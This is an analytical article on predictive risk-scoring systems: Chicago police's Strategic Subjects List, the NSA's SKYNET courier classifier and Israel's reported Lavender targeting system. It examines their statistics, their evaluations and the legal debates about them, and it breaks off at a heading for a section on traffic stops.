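Research on Chicago's arrest records had given police unusually good evidence that people whose associates are shot are more likely to be shot themselves. In 2013 the police department used this finding to draw up a list of 426 people. Within a few years it was scoring about 400,000 people, and some officers took having a score as a sign of gang membership.

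### Who gets shot in Chicago

Andrew Papachristos, then a sociologist at Yale, and his colleagues did the research. They linked two people in a network whenever police had arrested them together. A shared arrest is stronger evidence that two people know each other than two phones on the same bus, but the link exists only where police made an arrest. *Network exposure and homicide victimization in an African American community* (Papachristos and Wildeman, 2014) mapped 3,718 people this way and found that 41% of the community's gun homicides occurred within one connected group.

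Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto (2015), in *Tragic, but not random*, extended the method to the whole city, using six years of records. They found that 70% of nonfatal gunshot victims were in co-arrest networks containing less than 6% of the population, so people in the networks were at least 37 times as likely to suffer a nonfatal gunshot wound as people outside them. Chicago magazine, in an interview with Papachristos, reported that the networks contained almost 170,000 people and had 740.5 gunshot injuries and deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 62.1 for the city. These appear to be yearly rates, so more than 99% of the people in the networks would not be shot in a given year.

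Having contacts who had been shot raised a person's risk further. Each 1% increase in exposure to gunshot victims raised the odds of being shot by about 1.1%, and the effect extended to contacts two or three steps away. If the 1% means one percentage point, someone with one victim among ten co-arrestees would have odds only about 12% higher than someone with none, though Papachristos and colleagues call the effect of even small exposures dramatic. Most of the difference in risk between people in the networks and everyone else must have come from other things the people in the networks had in common, such as having been arrested.

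A later study, *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence* (2017), attributed 63.1% of 11,123 shootings to contagion, meaning that violence passed from person to person through social networks. Ben Green, who worked on the study, told *Communications of the ACM* that modeling victims was much more a job for public health.

All these studies predicted who would be shot, not who would shoot. Suppose one member of a group of ten friends starts a feud, and his enemies begin firing at the group. All ten are now in danger, but only one has done anything to cause it. A model trained on gunshot victims would correctly give all ten a high score, but anyone who read the score as a sign of dangerousness would be wrong about nine of them. Victims and shooters overlap a good deal in practice, so the score carries some information about who might shoot, but a study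 of victims cannot determine how much.

### The first list

Miles Wernick, an engineering professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led the team that built the police department's model. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, describes the first version. Its two features were the number of homicide victims who had earlier been arrested alongside a person and the number of such victims one step further away. The model covered five years, gave recent links more weight, and raised the score by a larger amount with each additional link. For some people with many links, it put the odds of being murdered at thousands of times those of the general public. The evaluators thought this was probably an artifact of the accelerating curve, and the model capped scores at "500+".

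The list's stated target was people at risk of being victims or perpetrators of gun violence. But the model predicted only who would become a homicide victim, and it did not use anything people had done themselves, except getting arrested with others. Police headquarters planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone who scored 500 or more. Staff then added and removed names based on their own intelligence information, so the final 426 people were not the highest scorers.

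The police department called people on the list "persons of interest". One of them, Robert McDaniel, had several arrests but only one minor conviction. A police commander visited him at home. Knight Science Journalism recounts that she knew his best friend had been killed and told him the same could happen to him.

Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out, and three of the victims were on it. The homicide rate among people on the list was 0.7%, roughly twice the 0.36% among 17,754 people with an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim. It was about 47 times the rate for the city as a whole. Saunders and colleagues describe people on the list as 233 times more likely to be murdered than the average resident, but that figure compares them with residents who had no criminal record.

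During the same year, 29 people on the list were gunshot victims or were arrested for a shooting. Only nine were arrested, so the other 20 were victims. This suggests the list was better at finding people who needed protection than people to arrest, although police don't catch every shooter.

### What being on the list did

Saunders and colleagues could not run an experiment, because the police would not choose people for the list at random. The evaluators instead built a comparison group from the 17,754 people with links to homicide victims, giving most weight to those who most resembled people on the list in age, arrests, police contact and score. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. People on the list still had higher scores and more second-degree links, so the evaluators adjusted for both.

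| Outcome within a year | Odds for people on the list, relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot, but the study had so few cases that it could have missed a large effect. The standard error implies that the true odds of becoming a shooting victim could have been anywhere from about 63% lower to 75% higher. Homicides across the city fell by 3.9 a month when the list came out, but the evaluators found a larger drop when they repeated the analysis as if it had come out in any of the six previous months. The decline had therefore started before the list.

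The increase in arrests for shootings attracted more attention, but it is based on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. If the five are out of the comparison group's effective size of 273, the raw rates are 2.1% for the list and 1.8% for the comparison group, so most of the difference appeared only after the statistical adjustment. The evaluators tested five outcomes, and a strict correction for this would leave the result just short of statistical significance.

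If the increase was real, the most likely explanation is that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting, as police told the evaluators. Another possibility is that the list led people to commit more shootings, but Saunders and colleagues found little sign of this. Headquarters staff may also have picked people they already suspected of violence, for reasons that did not appear in the data.

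Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two thirds of the 48 management presentations the evaluators observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. When senior officers did give advice, they sometimes suggested finding ways to detain listed people for longer. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal program of visits with an offer of social services. Some commanders also had trouble because the model did not separate "high-risk" people, who might be shot, from "high-threat" people, who might shoot someone.

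### Scores for everyone arrested

The department kept changing the model, and by the fifth version it scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviewed the last two versions. Both were meant to predict who would become a "party to violence," meaning the victim or offender in a shooting, within 18 months.

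| Version | What the model predicted | People covered | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2013) | Becoming a homicide victim | 426 listed | Co-arrest links to homicide victims |
| Fifth (last updated 2016) | Being the victim or offender in a shooting | 398,684 scored | Age; shootings and assaults suffered; arrests for violence, weapons and drugs; trend in criminal activity; gang affiliation |
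| Sixth (2019) | The same | 313,513 placed in risk tiers | The same, without drug arrests and gang affiliation |

The new label put victims and offenders in one category, so a high score could indicate a likely victim or a likely offender. The program also missed many potential victims, because it scored only people with an arrest. The Office of Inspector General pointed out that someone arrested for speeding could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not. In the pilot year, 85 of the city's 405 homicide victims had no arrest record.

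After a long legal battle with the Chicago Sun-Times, the city released an anonymous version of the data in 2017. Upturn's *How Strategic Is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List* found that 287,404 people, or 72% of those scored, were above 250, the level at which the police said people came "on our radar". According to a 2017 analysis by Chicago magazine, only 3.6% of everyone scored had been a party to violence. Even if all of them scored above 250, they would make up only 5% of the people above that level. The released file was probably incomplete, because Upturn counted 133,474 people with no arrests, while the inspector general found that everyone scored had at least one.

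Age explained about 89% of the variation in scores, according to Upturn, with younger people scoring higher. Past victimization was another major factor. A New York Times analysis, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that it mattered far more than arrests. This makes sense for predicting who will be shot, but it also means being beaten up could raise a person's score. Officers who took the score as a measure of dangerousness would then be more suspicious of the victim.

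It is unclear whether the later versions still used contacts. The police said they had moved away from social networks, and the inspector general found that co-arrests were no longer a variable by the fifth version. But in 2017 Wernick told South Side Weekly, a local newspaper, that the model adjusted scores in a second step, which could change a person's score if police had arrested them with someone who had a high score.

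The newspaper had asked Wernick about a Black teenager who had four drug arrests and had recently been the victim of an assault. The teenager had no gunshot wounds and no arrests for violence or guns, yet he had the maximum score of 500. About 240 other people whom the police labeled as gang-affiliated had similar records but lower scores. Wernick looked up the teenager and said that a relatively high number of the people arrested with him had been involved in shootings. Wernick's account is more convincing than the department's because he designed the model and could explain a score that the published features didn't account for. If he was right, the city's published list of features left out the one that mattered most in this case.

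### From possible victim to suspect

The department did have a program to help people at risk, called Custom Notifications. Police and community workers visited people at home, warned them of the danger and offered services such as job training. Chicago magazine reports that in 2016 the program attempted 1,024 notifications and completed 558, but only 26 people attended a meeting at which officials offered support. The visits also carried a threat, because the department's policy was to pursue "the highest possible charges" if police later arrested someone they had notified.

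Other uses had little to do with protection. The Office of Inspector General found that district commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria for a program of tougher prosecution, and that the police department listed it as part of its anti-gang strategy. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. The sheriff's office also had access, and the police sometimes told the mayor's office whether a shooting victim had a score.

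One district commander estimated that 95% of people with scores were gang members or their associates, and an intelligence officer said that all were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. The only training material for commanders dated from the third version, and two commanders knew of no formal training.

As in Rotterdam, the choice of whom to investigate could have affected later scores, because later versions of the model counted arrests as signs of risk. Nobody measured whether this happened in Chicago.

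### The department's defense

Police leaders argued that the scores worked. In May 2016, Monica Davey reported in the New York Times that more than 70% of that year's gunshot victims, and more than 80% of people arrested for shootings, were on the list. Those percentages are less impressive if "the list" meant everyone with a score, because it then covered about 400,000 people in a city of 2.7 million. Papachristos and colleagues had found the same share of nonfatal gunshot victims in a group less than half that size, using only records of who had been arrested together.

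Wernick gave a better defense, which was that the model was meant to draw attention to a very small number of people in extreme danger, as a search engine picks out the most relevant pages, and never to measure everyone's risk precisely. Jonathan Lewin, the police official in charge of the project, said that only about 440 people were on the list for visits. Saunders and colleagues report the developers' claim that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That rate is far higher than the first list's and could justify offering help to all 400, but it is a poor basis for tougher charges because 71% were not involved and the figure does not separate victims from shooters.

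Lewin denied that the police used the scores to guide arrests. He told South Side Weekly that people could face tougher penalties because of their own criminal activity, "which is what the score is based on", but the teenager's score was based mainly on other people's activity. A department spokesman also said the list was not used for enforcement, but the department's directives on prosecution and gangs contradict him. Critics sometimes overstated their case too. Chicago magazine noted that police had arrested 280 people with scores in four gang raids. Anyone with an arrest in the previous four years had a score, so the arrests are little evidence of how police chose whom to raid.

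Police also pointed out that race was not a feature, and Wernick said he had tested the model and found that people at the same risk got the same score regardless of race. That could be true even though 56% of Black men in their twenties had a score. The figure mainly shows how many men in this group the police had arrested, though Chicago magazine took it to mean that the police considered all the men with scores to be at risk. Still, officers could look up a score for each of those men, but not for anyone without a recent arrest, whatever their race.

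The department responded to the RAND evaluation by saying it covered an old version of the list. Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois objected that the police gave this answer whenever outsiders criticized the list, and asked what they would disown a year later. The inspector general's review supports her objection, since neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions two through five. Lewin defended the secrecy by saying that gangs might use the formula to identify vulnerable rivals, which is a fair reason to withhold names but not to hide how the police used the scores.

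### The end of the program

The department ended the program on November 1, 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. The Office of Inspector General published its review the following January and called the scores unreliable. The department had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. During that time, people could not lower their scores by staying out of trouble, and people arrested for the first time had no score. Some records lacked the person's age, the most important feature, and others showed criminal activity after the person's death.

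The review also criticized the program for counting arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. Someone who had been acquitted could keep a higher score because of the arrest, then face a harsher charge if arrested again. The office recommended that any future program treat arrests and convictions differently, and consider whether a score means someone is likely to be a victim, an offender or both.

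The department had also never obtained the model itself from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so when it decided to close the program in August 2019, it could not have calculated new scores without the researchers' help.

Later researchers returned to predicting only who would be shot, not who might do the shooting. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) did this with Chicago police data in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*.

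## Scoring whole populations for suspected militants: SKYNET and Lavender

Chicago's police scored only people they had arrested, but intelligence agencies can score almost everyone in a territory, looking for people who resemble a few known members of an armed group. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this on phone records from Pakistan in a program called SKYNET, which Edward Snowden's leaks made public. Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar system, Lavender, which they say marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza for possible bombing. The NSA's documents explain how SKYNET worked but don't show that it led to any deaths. The Israeli officers, who are anonymous, link Lavender to thousands of deaths. The Israeli military denies using such a system.

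### Learning from a few known members

Most classifiers train on examples of both targets and non-targets. An army looking for militants usually has only a list of known militants and a large population it knows little about, which includes militants it has yet to find. Computer scientists call training on such data positive-unlabeled learning. A program scores each person by how closely they resemble the known militants, and its users flag everyone above a threshold. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences did something similar with lists of customers.

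The method can work even though the unlabeled population contains undiscovered members. Suppose that 20,000 of a territory's million adults belong to an armed group, and the army has identified a random 2,000 of them. The data can't show directly how likely someone is to be a member, but they can show how likely someone is to be a *known* member, and

P(known member, given features) = c × P(member, given features),

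where c is the share of members the army knows, in this case 10%. Since c is the same for everyone, both probabilities put people in the same order. A 5% chance of being a known member means a 50% chance of being a member.

To turn scores into probabilities, an army needs to know c, which depends on the size of the group, and armies often have to guess that size. If the group had only 10,000 members, c would be 20%, and the same person would have a 25% chance of being a member. An army that overestimates the size of the group will overestimate each person's chance of belonging to it.

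The ranking itself is reliable only if the known members are typical of the rest. Suppose the army found its 2,000 known members by monitoring calls. It would then know many organizers, who use their phones heavily, and few fighters, who don't.

| Phone use | Members | Other people | Share who are members | Known members | Share who are known members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 5,000 | 495,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 0.36% |
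| Light | 15,000 | 485,000 | 3% | 200 | 0.04% |

Light users are three times as likely as heavy users to be members, but a classifier trained on the known members would give heavy users scores nine times as high, because it would favor people who resemble the members the army already knew how to find.

Testing the program is also difficult, because when it flags someone who is not on the list, the data can't show whether that person is a false alarm or a discovery. The only way to measure precision is to investigate a random sample of the flagged people, using a clear definition of membership and evidence other than the score.

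### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The NSA's June 2012 presentation *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* describes a search for couriers working for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. Analysts began with seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities belonging to known couriers. These may have belonged to fewer than seven people, since couriers swap SIM cards. The analysts wanted to find similar phones among roughly 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan.

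The classifier used 80 features from phone metadata, which records where phones are and whom they call but not what people say. A second set of slides, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, published by The Intercept, lists behavior that the wider program looked for, including swapping SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off often, and receiving calls without making any. The program also looked for people who traveled together or had contacts in common.

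The courier search itself looked for phone use similar to that of the known couriers, and did not follow chains of calls outward from them. The classifier could therefore flag someone with no connection to any courier, whereas Chicago's first list required a link to a homicide victim.

To test the classifier, the analysts removed each courier's phone in turn, trained the classifier on the others and on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the missing one. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. For each method, they set the threshold so that the classifier missed half the couriers, then counted the false alarms.

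| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 phones | Equivalent for 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 50,000 | 27.5 million | 0.64 (expected) |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 20,000 | 11 million | – |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra labels | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 | 21 |

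Grothoff and Porup (2016) reported the figure of 99,000 in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. For the lower rate, 0.008%, they gave 15,000 because they applied it to Pakistan's whole population. The NSA scored only 55 million phones, so the correct figure is 4,400.

Even with 4,400 false alarms, only about 1% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers if 100 couriers were using phones in Pakistan and the classifier found 50 of them. For half the flags to be right, Pakistan would need to have about 8,800 couriers. George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that a larger share of the flags would be right if the NSA scored only people within two steps of someone it already suspected. If 100,000 such people included half of the 100 couriers, the classifier would flag 25 couriers and 8 others. But people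 in that group probably behave more like couriers than the average Pakistani does, so the real false alarm rate would be higher. Being connected to a suspect would also become a condition for being flagged.

Seven couriers are too few to show how many others the classifier would miss. Even if they were a random sample, the threshold that caught half of them might catch between about 18% and 82% of all couriers.

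The slides show that the NSA tested the classifier on each courier after training it on the others. This avoids a flaw that Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, described to Grothoff and Porup: the test would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested on the same records. Grothoff and Porup also objected that the couriers came from one known cluster, while the other phones were a random sample. They argued that random sampling cuts ordinary people's ties to each other but leaves the couriers' ties intact, which makes the couriers look unusual. This would matter only if the NSA calculated its network features after sampling, which is unclear from the slides. Either way, couriers who work together may share habits, which would make it easier to find the seventh from the other six than to find a courier from a different network.

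### Extra labels and a journalist

After the switch to a random forest, the false alarm rate fell most when analysts added labels, from 0.18% to 0.008%. To get these labels, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in the matching reports and kept those of mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

These new labels were much looser than the original seven, since a report about a courier can also contain the number of his brother or his doctor. Choosing phones by their travel patterns also makes travel a better predictor of the label, whether or not the phones' owners were couriers. If the analysts counted the new phones among those the classifier had to find, part of the improvement came only from recognizing a pattern the analysts had selected themselves. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each courier's position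 in the ranking, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones, which it found encouraging. That is far more than chance would produce, but the NSA monitors people for many reasons. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reported that the visible part of this list included alleged members of Al Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have appeared in the reports that supplied the extra labels.

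One of the NSA's examples, in slides that The Intercept published, was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone probably had the highest score among those that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore. (Grothoff and Porup describe him as the highest-rated target overall, which the slide does not support.) The NSA labeled him a member of Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he "absolutely" denied. The slide also gave his terrorism watch list number, so US intelligence had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored him.

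The classifier arguably worked as a detector of couriers. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages, and a journalist who travels to meet Al Qaeda's leaders can leave much the same phone records as a courier. The classifier was meant to target people who carried messages for those leaders, but in effect it targeted people who traveled and used phones as couriers do. Analysts could infer from a high score that Zaidan was in touch with Al Qaeda, which anyone who watched his reports already knew, but not that he belonged to it.

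### Whether SKYNET's output led to strikes

The slides don't show that SKYNET's output led directly to a strike, though Grothoff and Porup suggested that the program might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The NSA called the results preliminary, and its second set of slides lists courier models as one of several tools whose results analysts reviewed. Couriers are also more useful alive, because they can lead to the people they work for, as one did in the search for bin Laden.

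The number of deaths is also too low for the NSA's list to have been a kill list. By Grothoff and Porup's figures, drone strikes killed 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan from 2004 onward, far fewer than the 99,000 phones that the first random forest would have flagged. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", which is evidence that metadata contributed to strikes, but not that this classifier did. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt*, programs such as SKYNET were more likely one source among several for analysts and commanders. A false alarm could still have done harm by making weak evidence from other sources look stronger.

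### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100. The rating expressed how likely a person was to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

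In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long investigation of each. After October 7 it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, according to a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., so the army turned to software to find them.

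That is hard for positive-unlabeled learning. If Israel knew of few junior members, most of its examples were people who had already attracted attention, and they may have behaved differently from the people it was now looking for.

Human Rights Watch identified the method as positive-unlabeled learning from a February 2023 talk by the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that Israel had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or one built on the same technology. It says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when many data points are unconfirmed. That description is too sweeping, because positive-unlabeled learning can rank people well when its assumptions hold, but there is no public evidence that those assumptions held in Gaza.

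Woodcock and Rehak give a similar account of the method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their June paper on Lavender. Woodcock, an international lawyer, describes the score as the probability of membership in *or closeness to* a militant group. A fighter's brother is close to the group without being a member, so a system that scores closeness targets many more people than the military wing.

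### Features that change meaning in a war

Nobody outside the Israeli military has published Lavender's list of features. The best-known examples come from a 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel. He describes a "target machine" that could use hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving often. The book does not mention Lavender, so these features are only a plausible guide to the ones Lavender used.

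Two of these features could easily lose their predictive value during a war. Suppose that before the war, 40% of militants and 5% of other people changed phones often, so the habit multiplied the odds that someone was a militant by eight. If bombing and displacement raise those shares to 60% and 50%, the habit multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A classifier trained on the prewar data would still multiply them by eight, and would now do so for half of civilians.

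According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defense workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. One of the magazine's sources said Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Such mistakes come from linking a phone to the wrong person, so a better classifier would not necessarily prevent them.

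### Broader labels and a lower threshold

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its labels were also too broad, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and applied it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defense workers. He warned that this would affect people other than those employees, because Lavender would learn to look for civilian patterns of communication throughout the population.

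B. said that his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system produced 37,000 potential targets. The number kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and broader definitions brought in more police and civil defense workers.

An invented example can separate the effects of the labels and the threshold. Suppose a territory has 20,000 fighters, 20,000 police and civil defense workers employed by the group that governs it, and 460,000 other adults. With strict labels and a high threshold, the classifier flags 50% of fighters, 2% of government workers and 0.1% of everyone else. The table shows what might happen if the army loosened the labels, lowered the threshold or did both.

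| Training labels | Threshold | Fighters flagged | Government workers flagged | Others flagged | Share who are fighters | Share affiliated with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters only | High | 10,000 | 400 | 460 | 92% | 96% |
| Fighters only | Low | 16,000 | 1,200 | 2,300 | 82% | 88% |
| Fighters and government workers | High | 10,000 | 6,000 | 920 | 59% | 95% |
| Fighters and government workers | Low | 16,000 | 12,000 | 4,600 | 49% | 86% |

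Lowering the threshold reduces the share of flagged people who are fighters and the share who are affiliated with the group by similar amounts. Loosening the labels cuts the share who are fighters from 92% to 59% but barely changes the share who are affiliated. Anyone who checked only affiliation would miss most of that drop in fighters.

### The check that gave 90%

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas", in the magazine's words, and the army then approved its widespread use. Elsewhere, the article says this result meant that 10% of the targets were not members of the military wing at all.

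Hamas governed Gaza and employed police, officials and civil defense workers, so many people affiliated with it were outside its military wing. If the check measured affiliation and a quarter of the affiliated people held civilian jobs, only about 68% of the sample would have met the formal target. The published account does not make clear which definition the staff used.

The 90% result also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. If it held for all 37,000 people marked, 3,700 of them would be wrongly marked. If it held only for the first 20,000, and just 60% of the 17,000 added at a lower threshold were correctly marked, 8,800 people would be wrongly marked. The sample's size is a smaller concern, since 300 cases would give a margin of error of only about three percentage points.

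### Decisions about what to do with the list

Labels, features and the threshold determined who was on the list, but the officers attribute much of the killing to the policy for acting on it. They said the army told them to treat Lavender's output much like an order. Before approving a strike on a suspected junior militant, B. spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, because the military wings had no women. This check could catch the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son.

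The officers also said that the army preferred to bomb these men at home, where other software could detect their arrival. Two of them said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks. An American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State told a defense magazine that the usual figure for a low-level commander had been zero.

A perfect classifier would not have prevented those deaths. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If 1,000 strikes each killed the target and ten civilians at home with him, and 10% of the targets were misidentified, the strikes would kill 100 misidentified men and 10,000 other civilians. Improving the classifier could save those 100 men and the 1,000 civilians at home with them, but not the 9,000 civilians at home with the men it had identified correctly.

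Some officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that wartime left no time to investigate every junior militant. B.'s argument has some merit, since angry and exhausted people also choose targets badly, but the officers gave no error rate for human analysts doing the same job. The argument about time depends on the assumption that the army had to attack tens of thousands of junior members.

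The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. This makes it hard to estimate how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply reproduced in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF calls some of the claims baseless and says others misunderstand the military's directives and international law. It denies using any AI system that picks out militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It says its software helps analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law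 and the IDF's further restrictions. The IDF says that what journalists call Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about military operatives, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

The rest of the IDF's statement concerns the strikes. It says that Hamas uses civilians as human shields, placing fighters and equipment among them in homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. The IDF says it attacks only military targets and operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and examines exceptional incidents. According to the statement, members of an organized armed group and people who directly take part in fighting are lawful targets, and the IDF's policy on this did not change during the war. The IDF says officers must weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and that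 it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It also says commanders should be judged on what they knew beforehand, not on the outcome.

The IDF also says it takes feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, and reviews each target and its surroundings before choosing a weapon. It says unguided bombs are standard in developed armies and that trained pilots release them at precisely calculated points, but that a clear majority of the munitions it uses are precision-guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

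The IDF's statement directly contradicts the officers on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, in which a Unit 8200 officer described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold. The IDF might mean that the software only ranks people and analysts identify the militants. The disagreement about human review is less direct, because the statement describes what directives require, while the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

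Releasing the results of the sample check and the definition its staff used would resolve much of the uncertainty. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Academic work cannot substitute for that access. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared Lavender with five other systems, including Amsterdam's Smart Check, and found that human oversight fails when users don't comply with it. But they relied on public sources, so their study does not independently confirm how officers used Lavender.

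### "NAZA" and the argument since September 2026

Abraham and Rachel Szor returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026. The title is a military term for expected civilian casualties, according to Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026). In +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'*, the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. Some of the six people in the 2024 article may be among them.

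Screen Daily reports that, according to the film, the army considered a 15% error rate acceptable. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the issue, because the army killed civilians in a calculated way and with full knowledge. The officers' account of the strike policy supports treating the error rate as secondary, since the army expected to kill most of the civilians in their examples.

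The IDF published a detailed rebuttal on October 1. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, or ignoring the results of strikes. The IDF also said that some of the film's witnesses were not fully qualified to testify, according to *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026). This objection is reasonable when an officer describes a stage of the process he never saw, but weaker when he describes his own work.

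The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents an interview on how the IDF uses AI to assess and reduce harm to civilians. The IDF could be using AI this way even if the officers are right about Lavender, because estimating how many civilians a strike would kill is a separate task from choosing whom to strike.

Ben Daniel (2026) blames people more than software in *Why 'NAZA' terrifies Israel's liberal elite*, published in +972 Magazine on October 2. He argues that the film destroys respectable Israelis' illusion of moral superiority, and he calls the army's most prestigious and highly educated soldiers the primary culprits of genocide. The officers describe people making the decisions that widened the list, though their account does not settle the charge of genocide. One officer said he had added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system on his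 own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### When in doubt, a civilian

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires armies to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, and states disagree about how strict the rule is. Just Security notes that the US Defense Department, in its manual as of 2016, denied that any such legal presumption existed. The department revised that passage in 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded from states' objections that commanders must carefully assess whether they have enough evidence to justify an attack.

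The rule sets no probability threshold for doubt, but it applies to each person separately. One of +972's sources said that officers did not need to be sure the machine was right about a particular target, because "statistically it's fine". A list can average 90% even when there is much more doubt about some of the people on it. If 800 people are 99% likely to be militants and 200 are 54% likely, the average is still 90%.

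Lowering the threshold when targets run short is even harder to reconcile with the rule. A man who scored just below the old threshold becomes a target because the army has run out of stronger cases, even though the evidence against him has not changed.

Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that people are targets, when the law presumes they are civilians. Woodcock and Rehak go further, saying that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. Just Security sees no particular reason to treat a program like SKYNET as inherently different from an informant, who can also be wrong, and asks how much weight people give to the result. That question seems the better legal test. Using a score to prompt a real investigation need not violate the presumption of civilian status, but using it to replace the investigation probably does. If IDF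 analysts examined every target independently, as the IDF says, the case against Lavender would be much weaker. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (June 2026) set out recommendations on military AI for states and other groups meeting in Geneva.

Loosening the labels raises a further legal problem, because police and civil defense workers are generally civilians unless they take part in the fighting or belong to an armed force. Whether civilians have lost protection depends largely on what they have done. Just Security warns that analyzing metadata could replace this test with one based on membership or social ties.

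It also argues that the law of war should let civilians know which actions and associations could put them in danger, so that they can protect themselves. People can choose not to carry weapons or store them at home, but a family that has fled and borrowed a relative's phone can hardly avoid changing its address and number.

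## US traffic stops prompted by driving patterns

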